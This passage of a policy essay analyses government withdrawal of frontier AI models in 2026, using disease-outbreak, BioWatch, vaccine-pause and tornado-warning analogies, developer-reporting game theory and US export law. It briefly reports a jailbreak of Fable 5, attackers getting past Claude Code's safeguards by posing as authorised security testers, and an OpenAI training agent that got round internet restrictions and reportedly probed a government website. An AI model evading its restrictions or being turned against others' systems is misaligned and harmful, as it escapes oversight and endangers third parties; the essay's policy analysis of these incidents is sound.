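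Sencer had also combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because they grew it in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but nobody had to decide that month whether to inject it. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it. At least one of the government's advisers had proposed stockpiling it.

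Public health officials had feared that a pandemic would outrun any vaccination campaign that waited for proof. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that, given the vaccine, they could have planned and finished the job within two months of a new outbreak. That seems optimistic, because at the programme's actual pace of about 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating 200 million would have taken 44 weeks. Frightened people would have come forward faster, but probably not five times faster, as a two-month campaign would have required. Waiting carried a real risk, so the trigger for starting injections would have had to be sensitive.

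Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't have this problem, because the developer can do it in hours. A government can therefore prepare for a withdrawal and then wait for a trigger without losing much time. If it has already withdrawn the model, the stopping rule has to work in the other direction and bring the model back. An order like the one in June could have included a rule along these lines, in which the deadlines are only illustrative:

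| What the order assumes | What would show that it's wrong | Deadline for checking | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak works | Testers fail repeatedly with the exact prompts | 1 day | The model returns |
| It gives attackers something new | Weaker models match the results, including on harder tasks | 4 days | The model returns |
| Only a withdrawal will stop it | A new filter blocks the technique and close variants | As soon as the filter is ready | The model returns with the filter |
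| The danger still justifies the outage | No official has renewed the order and given reasons | 7 days | The order lapses |

Under a written rule, officials in June would have had to choose one condition for lifting the order or acknowledge that they had two. The rule would also have scheduled the comparison with weaker models for the first week. Anthropic published its comparison on the eighteenth day, just as the government lifted the order.

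The last row matters most because an automatic end takes effect even if nobody acts. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's temporary recommendations in an emergency similarly expire after three months unless WHO extends them. Expiry can be dangerous if the threat is still growing, but officials who have a reason to renew an order can do so in an afternoon. Stopping is also easier if a president hasn't staked his reputation on the measure. Sencer and Millar list this among the lessons of 1976, and Trump reportedly authorised the June order himself.

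### BioWatch's false alarms

In 2003, the US government began sampling the air in big cities for signs of a biological attack. The system, called BioWatch, has about 600 collectors that draw air through filters. Staff take the filters to laboratories, which test them for the DNA of five dangerous agents. If an initial test is positive, the laboratory runs several more on different parts of the agent's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares an alarm, and a local committee of health officials and emergency services decides what to do.

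*Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, reports that BioWatch raised 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, none of which was linked to an attack or any threat to public health.

The tests were not careless. If 600 collectors had each produced one filter a day for those 12 years, the laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters and raised a false alarm over roughly one in 17,600. Few tests of anything are that reliable. But attacks are so rare that, as with the thefts in the earlier example, most alarms are false. Suppose that terrorists release one of the five agents once every 20 years, and that BioWatch always detects it. At about 12.4 false alarms a year, there will be 248 of them for each real one:

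$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{1}{1 + 248} \approx 0.4\%$$

A 0.4% chance justifies another test or a call to local hospitals, but not evacuating a city. BioWatch was accordingly designed so that an alarm starts a discussion rather than an automatic response.

Most of the false alarms occurred because the tests couldn't distinguish *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, from a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had had no reason to find out how common such relatives were. In 2011 and 2012 the programme adopted a stricter cut-off and new tests, including some that distinguish the dangerous species from the harmless ones. After the last change, in December 2012, there were no alarms through the end of 2014. GAO did not check whether the new tests were the reason, and the number of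 alarms had varied a lot before. But if the changes cut false alarms to one every five years, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 0.4% to 20% in the example above.

Anyone who monitors AI developers for theft will probably have the same problem. Large overnight transfers and unusual bursts of queries are mostly innocent, and nobody has published how often they happen. A government that wants to rely on such signals should first measure how often they occur over a few months of normal operation, because otherwise its first hundred alarms may all be caused by routine activity such as backups.

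A stricter cut-off can also miss real attacks, and GAO's findings on this were worse. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But the department had never set the performance requirements needed to show this, and it could not test the system by releasing live anthrax over a city. By 2015 the programme had an annual budget of nearly $87 million, and the government knew how often its alarms were false but not how often it would miss an attack. A developer could test a theft monitor more easily, by copying a dummy file out of its own storage and seeing whether anyone notices.

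### Omicron and the cost of reporting

On 25 November 2021 scientists in South Africa announced that they had found a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus, and WHO named it Omicron the next day. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and many others had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these governments were punishing the country for being good at finding variants.

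The restrictions came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories found it in a sample taken on 19 November, before South Africa announced the variant. The first confirmed American case was in a traveller who had returned from South Africa a week before the US ban began. The bans may have slowed the spread a little by reducing the number of infected arrivals. But southern Africa lost much of its tourist season, while the countries that had failed to notice the variant lost far less.

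The International Health Regulations are supposed to prevent this. Under Article 43, a country may go beyond WHO's advice, but its measures must not restrict travel more than the reasonably available alternatives would. It must explain any serious restriction to WHO within 48 hours and review it within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but can't force it to. The 2024 amendments changed little here, except that WHO's director-general may now help the countries involved discuss the measure. In effect, countries have agreed to report early without any firm assurance that others won't respond with excessive restrictions.

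This plausibly discourages reporting, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the reports that governments decide not to make. South Africa kept reporting, and its scientists announced two more Omicron subvariants, BA.4 and BA.5, the following spring. Omicron is therefore good evidence that reporting can harm the country that does it, but only weak evidence that this harm keeps governments silent. A country whose scientists are less independent might react differently.

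An AI developer has a similar choice. Suppose it suspects a theft, and reporting it would lead to an outage that costs the developer 100 units. If it keeps quiet, it has a 20% chance of being found out and penalized 300 units. Keeping quiet costs 60 units on average, so a developer that cares only about money will say nothing. The government can change this by raising the penalty above 500 units, as Australia's planned regulator might, or by responding to honest reports in ways that cost the developer less than 60 units. The milder response has an advantage, because a heavy penalty gives a developer that has already kept quiet a strong reason to stay quiet.

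The warning in June came from Amazon, which presumably didn't want its own customers to lose Fable 5. The next company in that position may tell only the developer. Officials might get more such reports if they routinely began with a measure that does little harm, and withdrew a model only when testing or a fast-growing threat justified it.

### Samples and logs

The comparison with disease is weakest on who can check a report. At Fort Dix, the New Jersey health department, CDC and an army research institute each identified the virus from the original specimens within 15 days of the soldiers giving them, so none had to trust the others' results. They also ruled out contamination, since the state laboratory had not kept any swine flu virus. Article 46 of the International Health Regulations supports this kind of checking by requiring countries to help diagnostic specimens cross borders.

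A jailbreak is the kind of compromise most like a biological specimen, because the prompts fit in an email and anyone with access to the model can run them. If Amazon's prompts had gone to CAISI, its British counterpart and a university on 11 June, all three could have had results within days. The obstacles were secrecy and the short deadline, and a government can address both. It can also share the prompts with only a few trusted testers, as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens.

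Evidence of unauthorised access or theft usually stays with the developer or an intelligence agency. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a log is complete, whereas any competent laboratory can confirm that a blood sample contains a virus.

Old records can help investigators even if they were collected for another purpose. Army researchers found eight of the 13 Fort Dix cases in stored blood samples that a programme studying a different virus had collected from sick recruits. Those samples helped Gaydos and colleagues date the outbreak. If a developer keeps its access records for a year, even if only for billing, investigators may be able to date a compromise in a similar way.

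An epidemic is also easier to detect than a theft of model weights. A flu virus that spreads makes people ill, and some of them see a doctor, so months without a case were good evidence against a pandemic in 1976, and a stopping rule could have relied on them. After a suspected theft of weights, months without an incident are much weaker evidence that no theft occurred. If a government withdraws a model over a suspected theft, it should set an end date at the outset, because it may never be able to rule the theft out.

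## Does precautionary withdrawal erode trust or set a good norm?

A government that withdraws a model will probably need to withdraw another someday, which will be harder if people no longer trust its judgment. Users also need to trust the model when it comes back, developers need to trust the government enough to tell it about faults, and other countries need to trust that an American supplier will keep serving them. An order that reassures users might still alarm developers and allies.

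No published poll appears to cover the June 2026 order, so its effect on Americans' trust in Fable 5 or in the government is unknown. The closest evidence of how users react comes from 2021, when regulators briefly paused the use of two Covid vaccines because of reports they had not yet confirmed.

### Vaccine pauses and public confidence

US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April 2021, after reports of a rare clotting disorder, and lifted the pause on 23 April. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, analysed two web surveys with 89,083 respondents, of whom 56,193 were unvaccinated. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant about or opposed to vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, and levelled off afterwards.

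Much of that rise may not reflect any change in opinion. As people who wanted a vaccine got one, they left the unvaccinated group, which raised the share of hesitant people among those who remained. By the surveys' figures, hesitant unvaccinated people made up about 43% of all respondents before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards. These figures don't look like a collapse in confidence, though there was no comparison group because the pause covered the whole country.

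The second survey described the pause to respondents and asked how it affected them. Their answers depended heavily on whether they already trusted the CDC, one of the two agencies that had ordered it.

| Effect of the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Less willing to take a different Covid vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |
| More willing to take a different Covid vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
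| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |

People are not always good at explaining their own choices, and someone who never intended to get vaccinated may cite the pause as a reason. *Stemming the tide of distrust* has the same problem. In its survey, 23% of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had strongly influenced them. They also had more doubts about whether the vaccines worked, but those doubts may have come first.

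Europe provides a better test because only some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused it, mostly for about a week, with nine that did not. The pause was associated with a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any Covid vaccine, and of 1.49 points in the share who had received both doses, but neither result was statistically significant. The reported p-value for first doses implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so a collapse in uptake is unlikely but a moderate fall is possible. The study left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, so it provides little evidence about long withdrawals.

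*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used weekly data on more than 35,000 people in the European Union and found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the AstraZeneca suspensions. The rise was mostly short-lived. Hesitancy rose by over 8 points more among people with little trust in science than among people with high trust, who hardly reacted. In the Netherlands, *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) drew on surveys of 2,628 people before and after the suspension. Their intention to get vaccinated did not change significantly, but their trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale.

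The news about blood clots may have damaged trust more than the pauses did. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which seems to draw on the same survey as Carrieri and colleagues, covers 35,390 people in 28 countries. Trust in governments, health systems and drug companies was lowest a few days before the suspension date, then levelled off or rose slightly. The survey recruited people through Facebook advertisements, so respondents may have differed from week to week. But if the pattern is real, a regulator that keeps a product in use to protect public confidence may lose that confidence anyway.

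Confidence can also fall in countries that don't act. Carrieri and colleagues cite a study of eight Western countries in which hesitancy rose partly because other governments had suspended the vaccine. That would make the countries in Jain and Lorgelly's comparison look more alike than if none had known what the others did.

These studies suggest that users would probably come back to an AI model after a short, well-explained withdrawal. The comparison is limited because people feared the vaccines would harm them, whereas a jailbreak of Fable 5 mainly threatened other people's computer systems. Fable's users therefore had less reason to fear the model when it returned, and perhaps more reason to resent losing it.

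### Tornado warnings and the fear of crying wolf

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they can show what happens when a government raises repeated false alarms, which a single pause can't.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas by the share of their warnings that had been false, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29% and injuries by between 14% and 32%. False alarms mattered about as much as the amount of notice that warnings gave. The Weather Service therefore couldn't expect to save lives by catching more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

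This study counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues came closer by asking people, within a month of a particular warning, what they had done. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people took protective action but, oddly, not how common they thought false alarms were. If false alarms make people less careful, the effect may not depend on people knowing how common false alarms are.

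*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. However, on average about 87% of the warnings in participants' counties were false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Because hardly any participants lived where false alarms were uncommon, the surveys could not easily have detected the effect of frequent ones.

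Lim and colleagues also describe research showing that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduce trust in the Weather Service. A government that waits for certainty in order to protect its reputation may therefore damage that reputation by missing a real threat.

Tornado warnings are an imperfect comparison for AI because they work only if people choose to take shelter, while a government can withdraw a hosted model whether or not its users believe the warning. A loss of trust would instead affect cooperation with the government. Developers might argue for days before handing over their logs, and companies might ignore an official notice to patch their systems.

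Officials can include this in the action threshold. In the earlier example of a live jailbreak, withdrawing the model was worthwhile above a probability of 7%. Suppose a false alarm makes developers and defenders slower to cooperate, and the government therefore prevents 25 units less harm the next time a report is true. If 17% of reports are true, this adds about 4 units to the expected harm from a false alarm, and the threshold rises only to 8%. If the slower cooperation lasts through the next ten reports, it adds about 43 units and the threshold rises to 16%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the risk of one false alarm is a poor reason not to act, and that officials have good reason to demand better evidence if the loss of cooperation would last.

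### What lesson did the June order teach?

Supporters of the order can argue that it held developers to their safety claims. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards it described as strong. If nothing happens when someone gets past such safeguards, a developer can exaggerate them without much risk. After June, every American developer knew that the government could order its best model off the market over a credible report, which gave it a reason to look for faults before release and fix them quickly afterwards.

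After the order, Anthropic quickly trained a new filter and promised to cooperate more closely with the government, which fits this argument fairly well. But nobody knows how much of this Anthropic would have done without the order. It had already let the government help test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and it may have made the promises simply to get its models back.

Some critics accept much of the case for government control. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears, and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. But it objects that the government issued the order without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. It also argues that the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic made it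 hard for outsiders to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attack on the company.

That seems to be the most serious criticism, because an order can only deter conduct that developers can identify. Developers who believe the administration's account of 12 June will learn to withdraw a model promptly when officials ask, while those who believe Anthropic's account may learn to keep minor faults from officials. Officials later said that the government had evaluated the risks itself, but they did not publish the evaluation, so each developer had to guess which lesson applied.

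The order also applied to only one company. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, complains that the order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the market, which gave Anthropic's main rival an advantage. He cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had succeeded more often.

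Cody concludes that the order did little for national security, but his example also supports the government's case. A model that succeeds more often is more dangerous than one that succeeds less often, and an official could reasonably set a limit between them. An order against one company can treat companies equally if the government publishes its limit and applies it to everyone. In June, an unnamed official said that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, but the government did not say where the bar was, so OpenAI could not tell how close it was to a similar order, and Anthropic could not show that the government had treated it unfairly.

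There is no public evidence that officials meant to help OpenAI, and an advantage for a rival doesn't prove that they did. But if a government can issue orders that apply to only one company, competitors have a reason to report faults in each other's models. Those reports might help the government find real faults, as long as it tests each report and then tries the same technique on the reporting company's own model.

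Industry now has to allow for sudden changes of policy. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, written while Fable 5 was still offline, Council on Foreign Relations president Froman argues that the government has few limits on how far it can intervene and that companies can't be certain what it will do. A month later, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) similarly concluded that the government can suspend a developer's main product with little warning. Uncertainty about whether the government will notice a fault does encourage care, as a supporter of the order might argue in defense of deterrence, but developers who don't know what counts as a fault mostly have an incentive to lobby.

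### What allies learned

Froman is more worried about other countries. He compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. He writes that users abroad must choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, which are less capable and carry their own risks. He expects some countries to accept the weaker models to gain independence. That would undermine Washington's aim of having its allies build on American technology.

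A better explanation might not have done much to preserve allies' trust. Users may stop worrying once Fable 5 works again, and developers may relax once they know the rules, but allies have learned that Washington can switch the model off. That remains true even if the June order was fully justified. Washington probably made things worse by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations first, while Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its foreign partners.

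The prediction that allies will build their own systems may still be too strong. Training a frontier model takes a lot of money and computing power, and a government that settles for a weaker model also gets weaker defences. Many governments will probably keep using American models and pay for a fallback. Before June, European governments were already planning to reduce their dependence on American suppliers, so a new European project wouldn't by itself show that the order caused it. It would be better evidence if a government cancelled an American contract and cited the shutdown, or started demanding a guarantee of continued service.

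### When does it pay a developer to report a fault?

In the earlier example of a suspected theft, a developer that cared only about money made a single decision about whether to report, and it kept quiet because concealment cost less. In practice, a developer deals with the same government for years, and each side can respond to how the other behaved last time. Economists call this a repeated game, and it can make honesty worthwhile even if the fine for concealment is small.

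Suppose a developer finds one serious fault a year. If it reports the fault, the government asks for a fix that costs 40 units. If it conceals the fault, it has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 100 units. Concealment costs 20 units on average, so a developer that thinks only about this year conceals the fault.

Now suppose that a developer caught concealing a fault also loses the government's goodwill. For the next nine years, the government responds to each of its faults by withdrawing the model, which costs the developer 100 units instead of 40. The lost goodwill is worth 9 × 60 = 540 units, and the expected cost of concealment becomes

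$$0.2 \times (100 + 540) = 128$$

The developer now does better by reporting, but only if it believes the government will respond mildly to an honest report. The table shows what happens as the developer comes to expect that the government will sometimes withdraw the model anyway.

| Chance that an honest report leads to withdrawal | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|
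| 0% | 40 | 128 |
| 25% | 55 | 101 |
| 50% | 70 | 74 |
| 75% | 85 | 47 |

As a developer comes to see withdrawal as more likely, it has more to lose by reporting and less to gain from goodwill, since even a developer in good standing may lose its model. In this example, the developer stops reporting once it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 52%. One severe response to an honest report is therefore unlikely to stop developers from reporting, but repeated severe responses could.

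If the government withdraws a model over an honest report, it may prevent some harm today but discourage further reports, and so lose several years of warnings. A minister who expects to leave office within a year has little reason to care about those warnings, which is an argument for written rules that bind the next minister as well.

It isn't clear how much the June order changed developers' expectations, partly because it didn't punish a developer for reporting on itself. Amazon reported the jailbreak, and Anthropic bore the consequences. The more direct lesson for developers may be to make outsiders sign confidentiality agreements, which would reduce the chance of discovery and make concealment easier.

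Precautionary withdrawal could discourage developers from disclosing misuse of their models. Cody recounts that in November 2025, Anthropic revealed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the tool carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group had got round the safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. This jailbreak had real victims and was arguably worse than anything in Amazon's report. A developer that expected to lose the product after such an admission might have closed the accounts and published nothing.

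Developers haven't obviously gone quiet since June. By late September, OpenAI had published six other reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models and a framework for disclosing more, according to an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). This counts somewhat against the critics. But OpenAI's agents had been active on other people's systems, where someone else might have noticed them, so hiding the activity would have been risky. A jailbreak that only the developer has seen is a harder test of honesty, and nobody can count the ones that developers don't disclose.

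### The pause OpenAI chose

In September 2026 OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models without a public order from any government. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the halt came after an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

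This case is a useful comparison because OpenAI explained itself much more fully than the US government had in June. It gave its reason and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The case differs in that it was not a compromise, since no outsider had gained control of anything, and OpenAI didn't need to rely on anyone else's report. On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The following month, the company said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to the November account, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds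 of an order to halt.

OpenAI had also slowed down before it was certain of a danger. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed an earlier slowdown partly to "preliminary evidence" that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework. A developer that acts on preliminary evidence about its own model can hardly object in principle when a government does the same.

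However, this openness had limits. The public appears to have learned of the September pause only around the 25th, about five days after it began. OpenAI itself set the condition for resuming, decided when that condition was met, and chose which incidents to describe. According to AsiaOne, the outside evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

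The pause also disrupted the public much less than the June order did. It stopped OpenAI's development work but left ChatGPT available to everyone who used it, including allies, and rivals did not gain customers overnight. OpenAI bore most of the burden and could end the pause whenever it liked, so the case isn't evidence of how a developer would react if a government imposed the same pause.

The government's reaction may matter more for trust among developers. President Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A critic could see favouritism, since Anthropic lost its models over a jailbreak while OpenAI faced no public order after its agents misbehaved on federal websites. The cases differ, though, because the agents don't appear to have exposed non-public information and OpenAI had already stopped work. The government could have cited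 these differences to explain its decision, but it hadn't published a standard that would let anyone check that explanation.

### Which features seem to matter

Defenders of precautionary withdrawals tend to say that four features protect trust: a stated reason, equal treatment, a short duration and a public account afterwards. The cases had these features to different degrees.

| | Johnson & Johnson, 2021 | AstraZeneca, 2021 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
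|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given at the time | Reports of a rare clotting disorder | Reports of blood clots | Risk of diversion abroad, with few details | An agent got round internet restrictions |
| Treatment of similar products | Other vaccines stayed in use | Countries differed | Rival models stayed in use | OpenAI's own choice |
| Duration | 10 days | About a week in most countries | Nearly 19 days for Fable 5 | 11 days |
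| Account afterwards | Regulators reviewed the evidence | The European regulator announced its finding | No government test results | OpenAI described its changes |
| Measured effect on trust | No collapse in confidence | A brief rise in hesitancy, no clear fall in uptake | None published | None published |

The vaccine cases are encouraging, but they can't show which feature of the regulators' response helped. In both cases, regulators gave a reason for the pause, kept it short and reported back. Salmon and colleagues credit open communication, and Jain and Lorgelly suggest that the short duration and reassuring messages helped, but neither study compared an open pause with a secretive one, or a short pause with a long one.

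For users, keeping the withdrawal short probably matters most, because they will mostly wait a week for a tool to return but will learn to use something else if it is gone for three months. Nobody has measured how long users of an AI model wait before switching. They would presumably switch sooner if the model had a close substitute, as Fable 5 had in Opus 4.8.

Developers have more use for a stated reason, because it tells them what to change. The reason doesn't have to include the secret prompts. A statement such as "Testers used this model to break into systems that no other available model could" would tell a rival developer what to test for without giving an attacker anything useful. Developers also need such a statement to judge whether the government has treated them equally. The Johnson & Johnson pause also singled out one company, but the reason was public, so anyone could see why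 it didn't apply to the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

A public account matters most if the alarm was false. Trainor and colleagues point out that no official tells people afterwards that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why, so they have to work it out for themselves. A government that admitted a mistaken withdrawal and published the test results would at least let people judge whether the decision had been reasonable at the time. It would also need to get the account to the people affected. In Salmon and colleagues' follow-up survey of 1,845 people who received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause, 17.5% said nobody had told them about the clotting risk.

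The studies provide more evidence on a fifth feature, how much people already trusted the authorities. The same pause raised confidence in safety monitoring among many people who trusted the CDC and lowered it among most of those who didn't. If AI developers react similarly, a company on good terms with officials would have taken the June order as a sign that the system worked, while Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration in court, had good reason to take it as punishment. Officials can't repair such a relationship when they issue an order, so they have to build trust beforehand through how they handle smaller reports.

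## What legal powers allow action before proof?

In June 2026, US law let the Commerce Department restrict two Anthropic models because it judged them risky, without proving that anyone had misused them or giving the company a formal hearing. It is still unclear whether that law covers hosted models, because the customer that sued over the order dropped its case once the models were available again. The European Union has powers designed for AI models, but they involve more procedure. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report incidents, and Britain mostly relies on developers' cooperation.

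### How an "is informed" letter works

Most US export controls rely on a public list of product types that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, can also require a licence without using the list. It sends a company an "is informed" letter identifying which of its exports BIS considers too risky, and the company needs a licence for them from then on. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

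The June letter covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, Anthropic could apply for licences through a BIS website, and the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

The offer of a licence was of little practical use because the regulation behind the letter requires officials to review applications with a "presumption of denial". A London bank that wanted to use Fable 5 would have faced refusal by default, although officials could have made an exception.

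### What the cited provisions require

The letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a controlled item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule, as published by BIS, sets no minimum probability and can apply even if nobody has tried to divert anything. That fits the reasoning behind action thresholds, since a 5% chance of severe harm can be unacceptable, but it also means officials never have to say what probability they assumed. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg story.

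The rule is narrower about possible recipients. It covers the intelligence arms of armed forces, and a separate rule covers other government intelligence bodies. Neither would cover a criminal gang with a jailbreak.

The letter nevertheless applied to foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing diversion, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A ban on serving any foreigner anywhere also fits poorly with the rule, which refers to requiring a licence for "specific exports", although the government could fairly answer that a Chinese officer might use a front company in France.

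The second provision is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which deals with emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It sets out an order of events:

1. Several government departments identify the technology together, using public and classified information.
2. They consider whether controls would actually limit its spread abroad and how controls would affect its development at home.
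3. The public gets a chance to comment.
4. The Commerce Department controls the technology, if necessary through interim measures such as informing a particular company that it needs a licence.

If the steps are read in that order, the letter is a quick way to control a technology the departments have already identified, and it doesn't replace the first three steps. The government might argue that an interim measure is pointless if it has to wait for public comment. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed this process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asked for the tests behind the decision, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide.

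One of their questions was whether other available models had the same abilities. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, written three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two standards. A government could control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first standard. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take back an ability that has spread, and agencies find that standard easier to apply. But it would cover nearly every frontier model. The second step above favours the first standard, since controlling an American model does little to limit an ability that Chinese models already offer.

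### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Export law applies to things that cross a border or reach a foreign national. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only an answer comes back. Lawyers disagree about whether anything in that exchange counts as an export.

The weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both treat them as technology the government can probably control. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

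It is less clear that export controls cover a model's answers. US regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyber-attack. If so, the government could treat such an answer as an export each time a foreign user received one. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help to make. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so this theory would support a filter better than a ban.

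A ban on all foreign use needs the broadest theory, that letting someone use a model releases the model to them, and the evidence against that theory is strong. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies rely on them. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to a technology doesn't count as its release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, and there would be little need for it if BIS already had that power.

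The government's best reply is probably that if a foreign laboratory can distil a model, giving it access is a slow way of giving it the model. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse engineering ordinary software. Skilled people can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation may be cheaper and more effective than reverse engineering, and because the exclusion doesn't cover sending a program abroad.

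The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic hasn't distributed it to them.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He calls the legal framework plausible "at least" on its face but finds it far from clear that remote use is an export. He thinks a blanket ban has to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users, a factual question already in dispute. The essay's narrower reading of "release" seems to describe existing law better, but a court might still have deferred to the government on national security.

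In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presents the government's practical case that officials who fear a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities should stop the export first and settle the technical arguments later. This is a sound reason for Congress to grant an emergency power, but it doesn't show that Congress had granted this one.

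Other laws are no better suited. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, but the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The export regulations lack this protection, which the Harvard essay treats as an advantage for the government. But the Commerce Department cannot use section 4817 against technology covered by the sanctions statute's list of exceptions, so the protection may still limit one of the two grounds that Lutnick cited.

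BIS could also have listed the models openly. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category for items BIS hasn't yet classified, which would have let other developers see what worried the government. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it.

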